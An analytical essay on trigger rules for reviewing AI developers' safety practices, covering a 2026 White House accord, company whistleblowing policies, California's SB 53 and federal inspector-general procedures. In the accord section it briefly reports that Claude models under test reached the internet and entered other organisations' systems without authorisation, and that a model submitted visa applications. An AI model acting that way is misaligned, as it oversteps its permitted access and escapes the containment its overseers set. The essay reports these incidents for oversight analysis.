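# What should start a review of an AI developer's safety practices: complaints, press reports, incidents and scheduled audits

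## What a trigger rule is and who reviews AI developers

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The details differ and the companies revise them, but in each framework the company mainly promises to test for certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and says when it will run the tests and what protections it will add if the results are bad. The company writes these promises and, for the most part, its own staff carry them out. Outsiders can read the framework, but they can't easily check whether the company followed it.

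A trigger rule specifies which events start a review, which sources can report them, how much supporting evidence is needed, and what must happen next. "Review" here means any organised check of safety practices, from a routine inspection to a full inquiry.

An invented case shows why it matters what starts a review. An engineer at an AI developer learns that her colleagues have deployed a new model internally without running a safety evaluation that the company's framework requires. She tells her manager, but nothing happens. Three weeks later, a newspaper reports the skipped evaluation.

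In this story, the developer broke a promise, but there was no accident. Nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, and it may be harmless. One engineer noticed the broken promise, one manager heard about it, and many other people eventually read about it. It is unclear at which of those points, if any, someone had a duty to open a review.

### Evaluations, audits and investigations

People use these words loosely, and the looseness causes trouble in a case like the engineer's.

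In a model evaluation, staff or outside testers give the model tasks, such as attacking a simulated company network, and record how far it gets. An audit tests the company's controls. An auditor might list every model that staff used internally over the past year, ask for each model's evaluation record, and compare the record's date with the date staff got access. Auditors do this on an annual plan and don't need to suspect a breach. An investigation looks into a particular alleged breach, for example to establish whether a team skipped an evaluation, who decided to skip it, and who knew.

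Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. A late evaluation might show that the model was safe all along, even though the company broke its framework. An investigation might confirm the breach without establishing what the model can do. An audit might miss the case entirely because the auditor sampled other models.

Evaluations, audits and investigations also start differently. The framework usually sets when an evaluation is due, and a plan sets when an audit is due. An investigation has no scheduled date, so someone must have a reason to begin one. Trigger rules therefore matter most for investigations, though they can also bring an audit forward or require a new evaluation.

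### Who could do the checking

The engineer's line manager could investigate the same afternoon, but he may be the one who neglected the evaluation. A compliance team checks that staff follow the company's rules and normally answers to management. Internal audit checks controls independently of the people who run them and reports to the board. A committee of independent directors can demand answers from the executives themselves. An external auditor examines only what her contract covers. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who have continuing access inside the company on terms agreed with it. A state attorney general or a regulator is the furthest removed from the company and can use legal powers to compel answers. Officials are already using these powers. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), state attorneys general,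 the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and congressional committees are growing more aggressive in investigating alleged harms from AI.

Broadly, the more independent the reviewer, the less she knows. The manager can ask staff directly, while the attorney general relies on what people tell her or what she reads. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy*, a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says that disclosure creates accountability only when people inside the company, or regulators, courts and the public outside it, act on what they learn. Disclosure through a newspaper story makes the facts available to every possible reviewer but doesn't determine whether any of them must act.

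### The parts of a trigger rule

Suppose the engineer's company had this rule:

> When an employee or contractor tells the compliance team that a required evaluation did not take place, and names the model, the head of internal audit must decide within ten working days whether to investigate. If she declines, she must give the board committee her reasons in writing.

The rule has six parts. The event is a report of a missed evaluation. Only employees and contractors may raise it, so a journalist or a former employee doesn't qualify. The credibility threshold, meaning how much support an allegation needs, is low, since the report only has to name the model. The head of internal audit decides whether to investigate. Her deadline is ten working days. The required outcome is a decision, with written reasons to the board committee if the answer is no. The rule guarantees that someone outside the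 team concerned will consider an investigation and leave a record of having done so, but not that an investigation will take place.

Small changes to the rule's wording can produce very different outcomes. The engineer's report doesn't trigger the current rule because she told her manager, not the compliance team. If the rule covered reports to any manager, the ten-day limit would have expired about a week before the newspaper story appeared. Without that limit, the head of internal audit could still have been considering the report when the reporter called. If the rule required documentary proof, the engineer might not have been able to trigger it at all, since a test that nobody ran leaves no paperwork. If the head of the team that skipped the evaluation made the decision, he would be judging his own conduct.

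A rule that lets anyone raise anything without evidence will bring in mistaken and trivial reports that take up reviewers' time, so the loosest rule is not necessarily the best. Drafters often deal with this by distinguishing the reviews a reviewer *may* open from those she *must* open, and by requiring more evidence for the mandatory ones.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

The best-known way of thinking about this choice comes from the study of the US Congress. Scholars commonly complained that Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz replied that these scholars had been looking for only one kind of supervision.

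Under "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, hoping to catch and discourage violations. Under "fire alarm" oversight, Congress does much less of this checking and instead sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. Legislators then respond when someone raises the alarm.

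McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reason to prefer alarms. A patrol spends much of its time on conduct that troubles nobody, and it misses some of the conduct that does because it only takes samples. A complaint comes from an aggrieved voter, so the legislator who fixes the problem gets the credit, while the complainants, the agencies and the courts spend much of the time and money needed to find it. McCubbins and Schwartz also thought that alarms would often be more effective, because statutes tend to be vague and legislators can learn from complaints which violations people mind.

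For an AI developer, a yearly audit plan is a patrol and a reporting channel for staff is an alarm. The argument for alarms is weaker here because it assumes that the people hurt by a violation will notice, as a farmer notices losing a subsidy. A skipped safety evaluation hurts nobody unless the model later does damage, and until then perhaps a dozen people know about it, all of whom work for the company and may own shares in it. A patrol can find the omission without a witness, but only if it has access to the records and looks in the right place.

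The engineer's case shows another weakness. Her warning was of very little use because the person she gave it to had no duty to respond.

### What the White House accord provides

The United States is now expanding patrol-style oversight. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had earlier reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

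The accord consists of a single page of commitments, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep models from hacking or from accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to make sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any issues.
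3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and to see that the company fixes what they find.

The third layer mixes two of the jobs described above, but the outsider's task is an audit, whatever their title, because they are checking whether the controls work. No layer explicitly includes an investigation.

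How far the accord binds the companies is open to dispute. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, whose author used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the committee that screens foreign investment in the US, notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly about standards. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties and that no federal agency supervises compliance.

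The companies have since agreed on specific dates, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The board committee's deadline is the least firm. The White House, quoted by the broadcaster CNA (2026), says the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet its own deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and then wait a long time for a finding.

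The accord contains almost no trigger rule, since no event in its text obliges anyone to open a review. The closest it comes is in its opening lines, which appear in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and under which companies are to see "issues" "promptly identified and resolved". The text does not define an issue or set a time limit beyond "promptly". The board committee hears from the control teams and the auditors, but individual employees and journalists have no route to it. The accord sets no credibility threshold for allegations because it makes no provision for them. Companies must fix the issues they find, but that helps only after somebody has found one. Even then, according to National Law Review, nothing prescribes what the committee must do when an auditor brings it a serious problem.

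This is a lot to ask of a page of voluntary commitments, and National Law Review calls some of the omissions understandable. The companies could write trigger rules into the internal standards due in January, or agree on common ones at their regular meetings, but they don't have to. The accord leaves them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight, which Wheeler (2026) objects to in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The six companies may end up with different rules for what starts a review.

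Events have already prompted actions that no clause of the accord provides for. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) reported in October that the federal task force took its first "action" after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman.

Other rules exist or are on the way. Crowell & Moring describe a wave of state laws that require developers to report critical incidents, an Illinois law that requires safety audits, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that overlaps with much of the accord. In June 2026 the president also ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before their public release. The administration has not published its rulebook, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) relays a report of a 30-day review window during which a company's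 own employees would have limited access to the model. Such a limit might have kept the engineer's colleagues from using their company's model for a while. But the scheme is for models headed for public release, so a model that a company keeps for its own staff may never enter it.

Suppose the engineer works for one of the six companies and the newspaper story comes out in February 2027, with every deadline met. The internal team might already have found the gap, if it checks models that only staff use. (The accord covers "deployment" without making clear whether internal use counts.) The external auditor might have found it, if her contract and sample covered such models. If neither did, the board committee has heard nothing, because the one manager who knew is not in the chain that reports to it. Even if every director reads about the skipped evaluation that morning, the accord doesn't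 oblige any of them to ask for a review. They may well ask for one anyway out of embarrassment. A firmer duty would have to come from the law or the company's own policies, and under many such policies much depends on whether telling a manager counts as a complaint.

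## When a concern counts as a complaint

When the engineer told her manager about the skipped evaluation, she may have been asking a question, raising an informal concern, filing a formal report or making a legally protected disclosure. One conversation can be more than one of these, and her company's duties depend on which ones apply.

If she only asked whether the framework requires an evaluation for a model that never leaves the company, she asked a question, and the company owes her at most an answer. If she said she thought her colleagues had broken the framework, she raised an informal concern. A good manager would look into it, and some companies expect managers to pass such concerns on, but usually nobody records the conversation and no deadline starts. A formal report is a concern she submits through a channel the policy or the law recognises. It brings stated duties, which might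 include an acknowledgement, an investigation or an update to the board.

Statute determines whether a concern is a legally protected disclosure, whatever the company calls the conversation. The main effect of that status is to protect the person who raised the concern from punishment, and she can lose that protection by telling the wrong person. For example, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, explains in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that, under a US Supreme Court ruling, the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation doesn't cover people who report only inside their company and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

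A law can also protect workers who raise concerns without requiring anyone to investigate those concerns. Britain's Employment Rights Act voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, but it doesn't make the employer investigate one. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who left Google in October 2026, had signed a confidentiality agreement that he said barred him from ever criticizing the company. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he says he objected to the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and nothing changed. It was only after he and a colleague had gone public that Google told staff it wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left.

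### Anthropic's noncompliance policy

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three main channels for staff with safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company's published duty to investigate applies to breaches of the RSP.

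Anthropic set out the details in a separate noncompliance policy, first published in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), that version covered suspected breaches of the RSP and left other misconduct to unpublished policies. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside tool. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive responsible for carrying out the RSP, who was then Jared Kaplan. Reports about the RSO's behaviour went to Anthropic's president.

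Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of RSP updates that the revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible breaches. The log runs to late May and lists no later revision.

Under the informal route, an employee can ask a leader whether something might be a breach without accusing anybody. The conversation doesn't start an investigation unless the employee files a report or the leader confirms filing one. Without that confirmation, the employee should assume the leader hasn't filed one, even if the leader seemed worried.

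Once somebody has filed, the noncompliance clause in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what must follow. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the steps are:

1. **Intake.** Staff may give their names or stay anonymous, and they have a choice of recipients. The choice must include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO.
2. **Investigation.** Anthropic promises to "promptly investigate" when it receives a report.
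3. **Correction and record.** If the investigation substantiates the report, the company takes "appropriate and proportional corrective action". It documents the report and its findings.
4. **Telling the board.** The board gets quarterly updates on reports, including those that the company couldn't substantiate. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly, and it may also tell the public.

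This trigger is strong by industry standards. The report need only concern "potential noncompliance", the clause requires no evidence, and nobody has the discretion to reject a report. A short anonymous message should therefore be enough.

The clause is weaker on the investigation itself. Anthropic doesn't define "promptly" in days or name the investigator. The RSO approves deployment decisions and is also responsible for "receiving and addressing" reports of noncompliance, so he could examine a deployment he had approved. An employee can avoid this by choosing another recipient, if she knows he approved it.

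The December policy named the president as the recipient of reports about the RSO's conduct, while the RSP requires at least one recipient to be a board member. This may change little, because Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has also sat on its board. She is the chief executive's sister, and sending a report to her would satisfy both rules without any independent director seeing it. The RSP clause also does not expressly prevent the RSO from seeing a report about himself.

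Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February, contains the same clause, and none of the five changes that Anthropic lists for July alters it. One of those changes does affect which employees have enough information to complain. Anthropic had promised to show its complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some of the material is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. The company expects employees to object if the public version of a report leaves out too much, but fewer of them can now compare that version with the complete report.

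How much an employee can report also depends on how much the company has promised. Anthropic describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments", so missing one is presumably not a breach. The current RSP also gives less detail than earlier versions about which evaluations the company will run. An Anthropic engineer reporting a skipped evaluation would have to connect it to something the company still firmly promises to do.

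### OpenAI's two kinds of concern

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns" and treats them differently, so the consequences of a report depend mostly on its subject.

At OpenAI, misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk in the workplace. Staff can report it to a manager, to the legal, HR or compliance teams, or through the anonymous Integrity Line, which the company introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and, if the allegation is credible, gives the case to an investigation team. The investigator collects documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether a violation occurred, then settles the outcome with the appropriate manager. The person who made the report gets an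 update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. If the allegations are serious enough, OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee.

At OpenAI, an AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI prefers that staff raise these concerns in ordinary discussions, because evaluating them takes a lot of context, but anyone can take one to the compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time. The compliance team then asks subject experts whether "the right decision makers" have decided, or are deciding, "based on sufficient information". If so, the team can leave the matter with them. Otherwise it can escalate to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process "is not considered a formal investigation" and sets no deadline for finishing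 it.

The split has a reasonable basis. Two researchers can disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release without either having done anything wrong. An investigator looking for a culprit would get in the way, so it is better to check that the right people have the right information.

OpenAI's first example of an AI safety concern is "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", and whether a company followed its own framework is often a plain question of fact. *Intentional* violations of policies on the safe development or testing of AI count as misconduct. A breach of the safety framework can be treated as a safety concern or as misconduct, depending on whether it was intentional.

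AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's shorter 2024 policy and complained that it was unclear what would trigger an independent investigation. It found that the new version significantly or partially addressed eight of its thirteen recommendations, and it considered the separate category for AI safety concerns an improvement. The category makes clear that staff may raise such concerns and gives those concerns a route to the board. But concerns in this category do not get a formal investigation, which answers part of AIWI's question. AIWI's remaining criticisms include the lack of any appeal for staff who disagree with an outcome and doubts about the compliance team's independence from executives.

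### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

There is no full policy to review for these three companies. Most of the public detail comes from *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The companies filled in the answers themselves.

Google DeepMind gave stronger answers than xAI. It told the institute that its policy covers breaches of its safety framework. It said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that staff may escalate inside the company and to regulators if it misses those deadlines. xAI said its policy is not public, covers only violations of laws and regulations, and sets no timelines. Both companies said the staff who handle whistleblowing reports can open investigations without management's approval, even into senior managers.

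Outsiders can't compare these answers with the underlying documents. Google DeepMind described its policy as public and gave a link to Google's code of conduct, but also mentioned several internal policies. AIWI didn't accept this as publication, and in January 2026 it listed Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as companies that had yet to publish their policies. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, was more generous, citing Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress (Fortune, 2025).

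Fortune noted that Meta was the only one of the five American companies that didn't respond to the institute's survey. An undated comparison in AIWI's *AI Companies* lists Meta as having minimal disclosure and no public policy. In the same comparison, none of the six companies had published the outcomes of its whistleblowing system. Even a policy that looks good on paper is therefore hard to judge, because outsiders don't know how many reports arrive or how many lead to action.

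### What California requires

California law now requires some of this. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, added whistleblower rules to section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code.

The rules protect "covered employees", meaning employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee may make a report if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. She may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who has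 the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The developer may not punish her for reporting or use a contract to stop her.

Violations of the Act are likely to matter more in practice, because the Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that breaks its published framework therefore breaks state law. At a company like xAI, whose policy covers only legal violations, the policy could then cover a skipped evaluation. Anthropic, however, handles SB 53's requirements in compliance documents separate from the RSP, so a breach of the RSP is not automatically a breach of the Act.

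Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share each report and its response with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses.

AIWI compared these duties with OpenAI's policy and found no commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or the required yearly notice to employees of their rights. It also found no separate procedure for reports about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this even though the policy doesn't mention it. AIWI praised OpenAI for letting all staff use the anonymous channel, since the Act requires one only for covered employees.

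SB 53's requirement to report on "the status" of an investigation implies that there is one, but the section doesn't say who should conduct it, how deep it must go, what evidence it should gather or when it must end. A company could interview everyone involved and test the model, or it could ask one manager for an explanation and end the investigation there. It might also just send monthly messages saying that the matter is under review. Directors must receive the reports, but the Act doesn't require them to do anything in response.

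### The skipped evaluation under each rule

The newspaper story appears three weeks after the engineer speaks to her manager. The table shows what that conversation triggers under each rule, and what the company would have had to do by the day of the story if she had also filed a formal report on the day she spoke to her manager.

| Rule | Effect of telling the manager | Due by day 21 if she files on day 1 |
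|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No investigation, unless she files or a leader confirms filing | A prompt investigation, with no date for finishing |
| OpenAI, misconduct | Counts as a report | An acknowledgement; the update is due by day 30 |
| OpenAI, AI safety concern | Ordinary discussion | A compliance review, with no time limit |
| Google DeepMind (survey answers) | Not public | An acknowledgement; an update is due by day 30 |
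| xAI (survey answers) | Counts as a report if the concern is a breach of law | Nothing by a fixed date |
| SB 53 | Protects her if she is a covered employee and the subject qualifies | Nothing by a fixed date; updates are monthly |

Even if the engineer reports the concern correctly, none of these rules guarantees that the directors will hear about the skipped evaluation before it appears in the press. The next quarterly update, at Anthropic or under SB 53, may be two months away. Anthropic must tell its board sooner about a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, but without the evaluation it is harder to tell whether this report does. The investigator might have to order that evaluation before anyone could say whether the board is entitled to prompt notice.

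At OpenAI, the engineer has to work out what kind of concern she has. It is an AI safety concern if her colleagues forgot the evaluation, but misconduct if they skipped it on purpose, in which case her conversation with the manager already counts as a report. She probably doesn't know which happened, and finding out is the purpose of an investigation. The compliance team faces the same difficulty if it treats the matter as a safety concern. If a senior executive knew about the missing evaluation and approved the model anyway, the team could conclude that the right person had made an informed decision and take no further action, even though a knowing breach is more serious than an accidental one.

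OpenAI's policy also lists unauthorised disclosures to outsiders, "including media leaks", as misconduct. If a staff member told the newspaper about the skipped evaluation, the leak would qualify for a formal investigation, but the skipped evaluation itself might not. The policy does protect reports to public authorities, and its appendix for the European Union recognises that the law there sometimes protects going to the press, for instance after a company has failed to act on an internal report in time.

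California law would probably protect the engineer's conversation with her manager if she works on safety risks and the evaluation was part of the company's published framework. If she doesn't work on safety risks, she isn't a covered employee under that law and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report legal violations to a supervisor. Neither protection requires the manager to pass her message on.

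### Whether to require a formal step

Companies have good reasons not to treat every worried remark as a complaint. A filed report provides a date from which to count deadlines and proof that the company received it. It also helps the people it accuses, because they can answer a written allegation about a particular model and date, while a rumour that somebody "cut corners" is very hard to rebut.

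Another problem is that investigators would have little time for anything else if every conversation about a small lapse required a documented investigation. Staff at an AI developer argue about safety as part of their jobs, and some breaches are minor. In 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal.

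The best argument for an informal route is probably that people speak more freely when they know a half-formed doubt won't put a colleague under investigation. An employee may also want that freedom for her own sake, since in a small team everyone can guess who filed an anonymous report. Anthropic's informal route lets her find out whether she has misunderstood the rules before she makes a formal complaint.

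But a formal step puts the burden on the person with the most to lose. AIWI cites figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme, in which 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, but 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. On its own, the 95% figure exaggerates the danger of reporting internally, because most whistleblowers start inside the company, so most victims of retaliation will have too, and a company can hardly punish someone it doesn't know about. Still, the engineer has reason to hesitate before putting her name on a form.

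A formal step also allows a company to know about a problem without having to act on it. The manager knows, and perhaps his manager does, but the compliance team can truthfully tell the board that it has received no reports. Employees who don't know the rules may believe they have already complained, so the engineer might spend three weeks waiting for the result of an investigation that nobody has opened.

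The case for open debate is strongest when the concern is a matter of judgment, such as whether a safeguard is good enough or a test is too easy. It is much weaker when the concern is that a required step didn't happen. The engineer is saying that a particular record should exist and doesn't, and someone with access could check this in an afternoon without accusing anybody.

A company could therefore leave arguments about risk informal but require managers to file whenever an employee tells them that a specific required step is missing. OpenAI already expects its managers to "promptly escalate issues", but it sets no deadline and doesn't require a record if they decide against it. At Anthropic, a leader can file after an informal conversation but doesn't have to. Filing would take the manager a few minutes. If it had been the default for missing steps, the engineer's warning would have reached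 someone responsible for investigating it nearly three weeks before the newspaper story.

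## How credible an allegation must be: the rules of inspectors general

If the engineer's manager had filed her concern, somebody would have had to decide whether it was solid enough to investigate. AI developers' policies give little guidance on this. Anthropic promises to investigate every report of potential noncompliance, and the only test in OpenAI's misconduct process is whether an allegation is credible.

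Since 1978, when Congress passed the Inspector General Act, the US government has been writing rules on how credible an allegation must be. An inspector general is an official inside a federal agency who audits and investigates that agency and whose independence the law protects. The rules for inspectors general, and for a related office that takes disclosures from federal employees, distinguish the reviews an official *may* open from the steps somebody *must* take. The standard is very low for opening a review and higher for the mandatory steps, where it varies with what the rule requires.

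### What an inspector general may open

The Inspector General Act is now chapter 4 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. Section 406 lets each inspector general make any investigation of the agency's programs that she judges "necessary or desirable". She doesn't need a complaint or any evidence to begin.

Section 407 of the U.S. Code sets a very low bar for investigating complaints from the agency's employees. An inspector general "may receive and investigate" information about the "possible existence" of a violation of law, rules or regulations, or of mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health and safety.

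The Act also bars managers from punishing an employee for a complaint that turns out to be wrong, unless she knew it was false or showed willful disregard for whether it was true. The inspector general must keep her name confidential unless she consents or disclosure becomes unavoidable during the investigation.

A low bar is more practical when the official can easily check a weak allegation. Inspectors general have a right to timely access to their agency's records, and they can subpoena documents from outsiders such as contractors. If the agency unreasonably refuses a request, the inspector general must report this to the agency's head, and if the information still hasn't arrived 30 days later, she must notify Congress. An external auditor at an AI developer has no such legal powers, so the same allegation may be much harder for her to check.

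### How complaints get sorted

Most hotline complaints don't need a full investigation, so an inspector general's office needs a way to sort them. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which sets common standards for these offices, revised its rules on this in July 2025. Its *Quality Standards for Investigations* (2025) changed several uses of "should" in the 2011 edition to "must", including in the parts on handling complaints and opening cases.

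An office must now evaluate each complaint and either start investigating, refer the matter to another authority, or take no further investigative action. It must have written guidelines for this choice that say how senior the approver must be. It must also track each complaint to a final resolution and record in the case file any decision not to investigate.

The standards don't set a credibility threshold. An office compares each complaint with its own "investigative functions, priorities, and guidelines", so it can believe a complaint and still turn it away because other work matters more. That is sensible for an office with limited staff, but a closed file therefore doesn't show that the allegation was weak. An AI developer that copied this system would do well to record whether it checked a complaint and found it wrong or had no time to check, so that a director reading the log a year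 later can tell which happened.

Referral can also send a complaint to the wrong person. Sending a suspected crime to the FBI makes sense, but offices also refer complaints to program managers, and in the engineer's case that could return her complaint to the man who ignored it. CIGIE's independence standard addresses part of this problem by treating an investigator's earlier role in managing a program as a possible source of bias. Under the standard, the investigative function should also be outside the reporting line of the people under investigation. But these provisions are about investigators and don't expressly cover a manager who receives a referral.

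The Act lets an inspector general open or decline any review, at her own judgment. Her independence also has limits. President Trump fired at least 17 inspectors general in January 2025, according to POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*. Congress has therefore removed some decisions from the inspector general's discretion.

### When somebody must act

Under section 404(d) of the U.S. Code, an inspector general who has "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone has violated federal criminal law must promptly report the suspected violation to the Attorney General. She can't withhold the report because she thinks the matter is too small or too embarrassing.

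A fuller duty involves the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an independent agency that takes disclosures of wrongdoing from federal employees. (It is unrelated to the special counsels whom the Justice Department sometimes appoints to run sensitive prosecutions.) Section 1213 of the U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

1. **Disclosure.** A current or former employee, or a job applicant, gives OSC information that she reasonably believes is evidence of wrongdoing. The categories are a violation of any law, rule or regulation, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, and a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.
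2. **Threshold.** OSC has 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the information discloses such wrongdoing. Until 2017 it had 15.
3. **Investigation.** If the answer is yes, OSC must send the information to the head of the agency concerned, who must investigate and report in writing within 60 days. OSC can agree in writing to a longer period.
4. **Checking the answer.** The agency head signs the report, which must describe the investigation, the evidence, any violations and any action taken or planned. The whistleblower normally gets a copy and 15 days to comment. OSC judges whether the findings appear reasonable, may ask for a supplement, and sends the report to the President and the relevant committees of Congress.

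If an agency head misses the deadline, OSC must tell the President and the committees that it did not receive the report.

The section doesn't define "substantial likelihood" or attach a percentage to it. Mismanagement has to be gross to qualify, but even a minor violation of a rule is enough. The engineer would therefore find it easier to show that her colleagues broke a rule on the project than that they grossly mismanaged it.

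To compel an investigation, OSC must also have received the information from a current or former employee of the agency concerned, an applicant to it, or a federal employee who learned of the problem through her work. If anyone else brings the information, OSC may still pass it on, and the agency head must reply within a reasonable time saying what the agency is doing about it. OSC can use the same procedure for an eligible whistleblower whose evidence is too weak for OSC to compel an investigation, provided she consents. If OSC decides not to pass her information on, it must give her its reasons and tell her which other offices might take the case.

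### How often disclosures pass OSC's test

Very few do, according to the figures in the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disclosures | 928 | 1,237 | 1,757 | 2,535 |
| Referred to agency heads for investigation | 27 | 19 | 28 | 23 |
| Agency reports sent to the President and Congress | 74 | 70 | 43 | 49 |
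| Wholly or partly substantiated | 45 | 44 | 34 | 30 |
| Not substantiated | 29 | 26 | 8 | 17 |

In 2025, OSC referred about one case for every 110 new disclosures, down from one for every 34 three years earlier. The wording of the test didn't change in that time. The number of disclosures nearly tripled, while the number of referrals stayed in the twenties or just below.

There are at least two explanations. The additional disclosures may have been weaker, in which case the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (OSC) was right to close them. Or OSC and the agencies may only be able to handle about two dozen of these investigations a year, so that in practice a disclosure must be stronger to be investigated when more people complain. The published totals don't show which explanation is right, but the second is plausible. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification and Performance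 Budget Goals*, OSC says that its funding has been flat since 2024 and that it is increasingly hard to meet deadlines and maintain the quality of its service. The unit that reviews disclosures has about ten staff and a budget of $2.8 million for 2026. At 2025 volumes, that is about 250 disclosures per person and $1,100 per disclosure. These figures are very rough because the unit also reads the agencies' reports and other units handle some of the cases. OSC still met the 45-day limit in 97% of cases in 2025.

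Agencies confirmed at least part of the allegation in about two-thirds of the investigations they reported on over the four years. The reports outnumber the referrals, presumably because many respond to referrals from earlier years. If so, agencies often take much longer than 60 days.

A confirmation rate of two-thirds looks high, especially since the agencies were investigating themselves. It suggests that OSC's test is strict and that most disclosures that pass it deserve an investigation. The rate gives no information about the roughly 2,500 disclosures that OSC closed in 2025 without an investigation.

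One of the confirmed cases resembles the engineer's, because in both an organisation failed to carry out a required check and the people in a position to know about it worked there. Employees of the Mine Safety and Health Administration told OSC that their agency had labelled active mines in the US Pacific territories as "abandoned", which let it skip inspections that federal law requires. The investigation confirmed this and found that the agency had misled Congress about its inspection rates. Before the investigation ended, the Labor Department's inspector general issued an alert about the miners' safety.

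Making the agency head responsible for the investigation is the most questionable part of the procedure. It has a practical basis, since ten people at OSC can't investigate the whole federal government and the agency has the records and the expertise. The whistleblower, who knows the facts, also has a right to comment and can challenge a whitewash. But OSC judges a report written by the accused organisation, so a well-drafted report based on a poor investigation may still pass.

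### Urgent concerns

Intelligence agencies have a separate procedure because their employees can't simply describe a secret program to a member of Congress. The *National Security Act of 1947* (U.S. Congress, 2025), as amended, lets an employee or contractor report an "urgent concern" to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who must decide whether it "appears credible".

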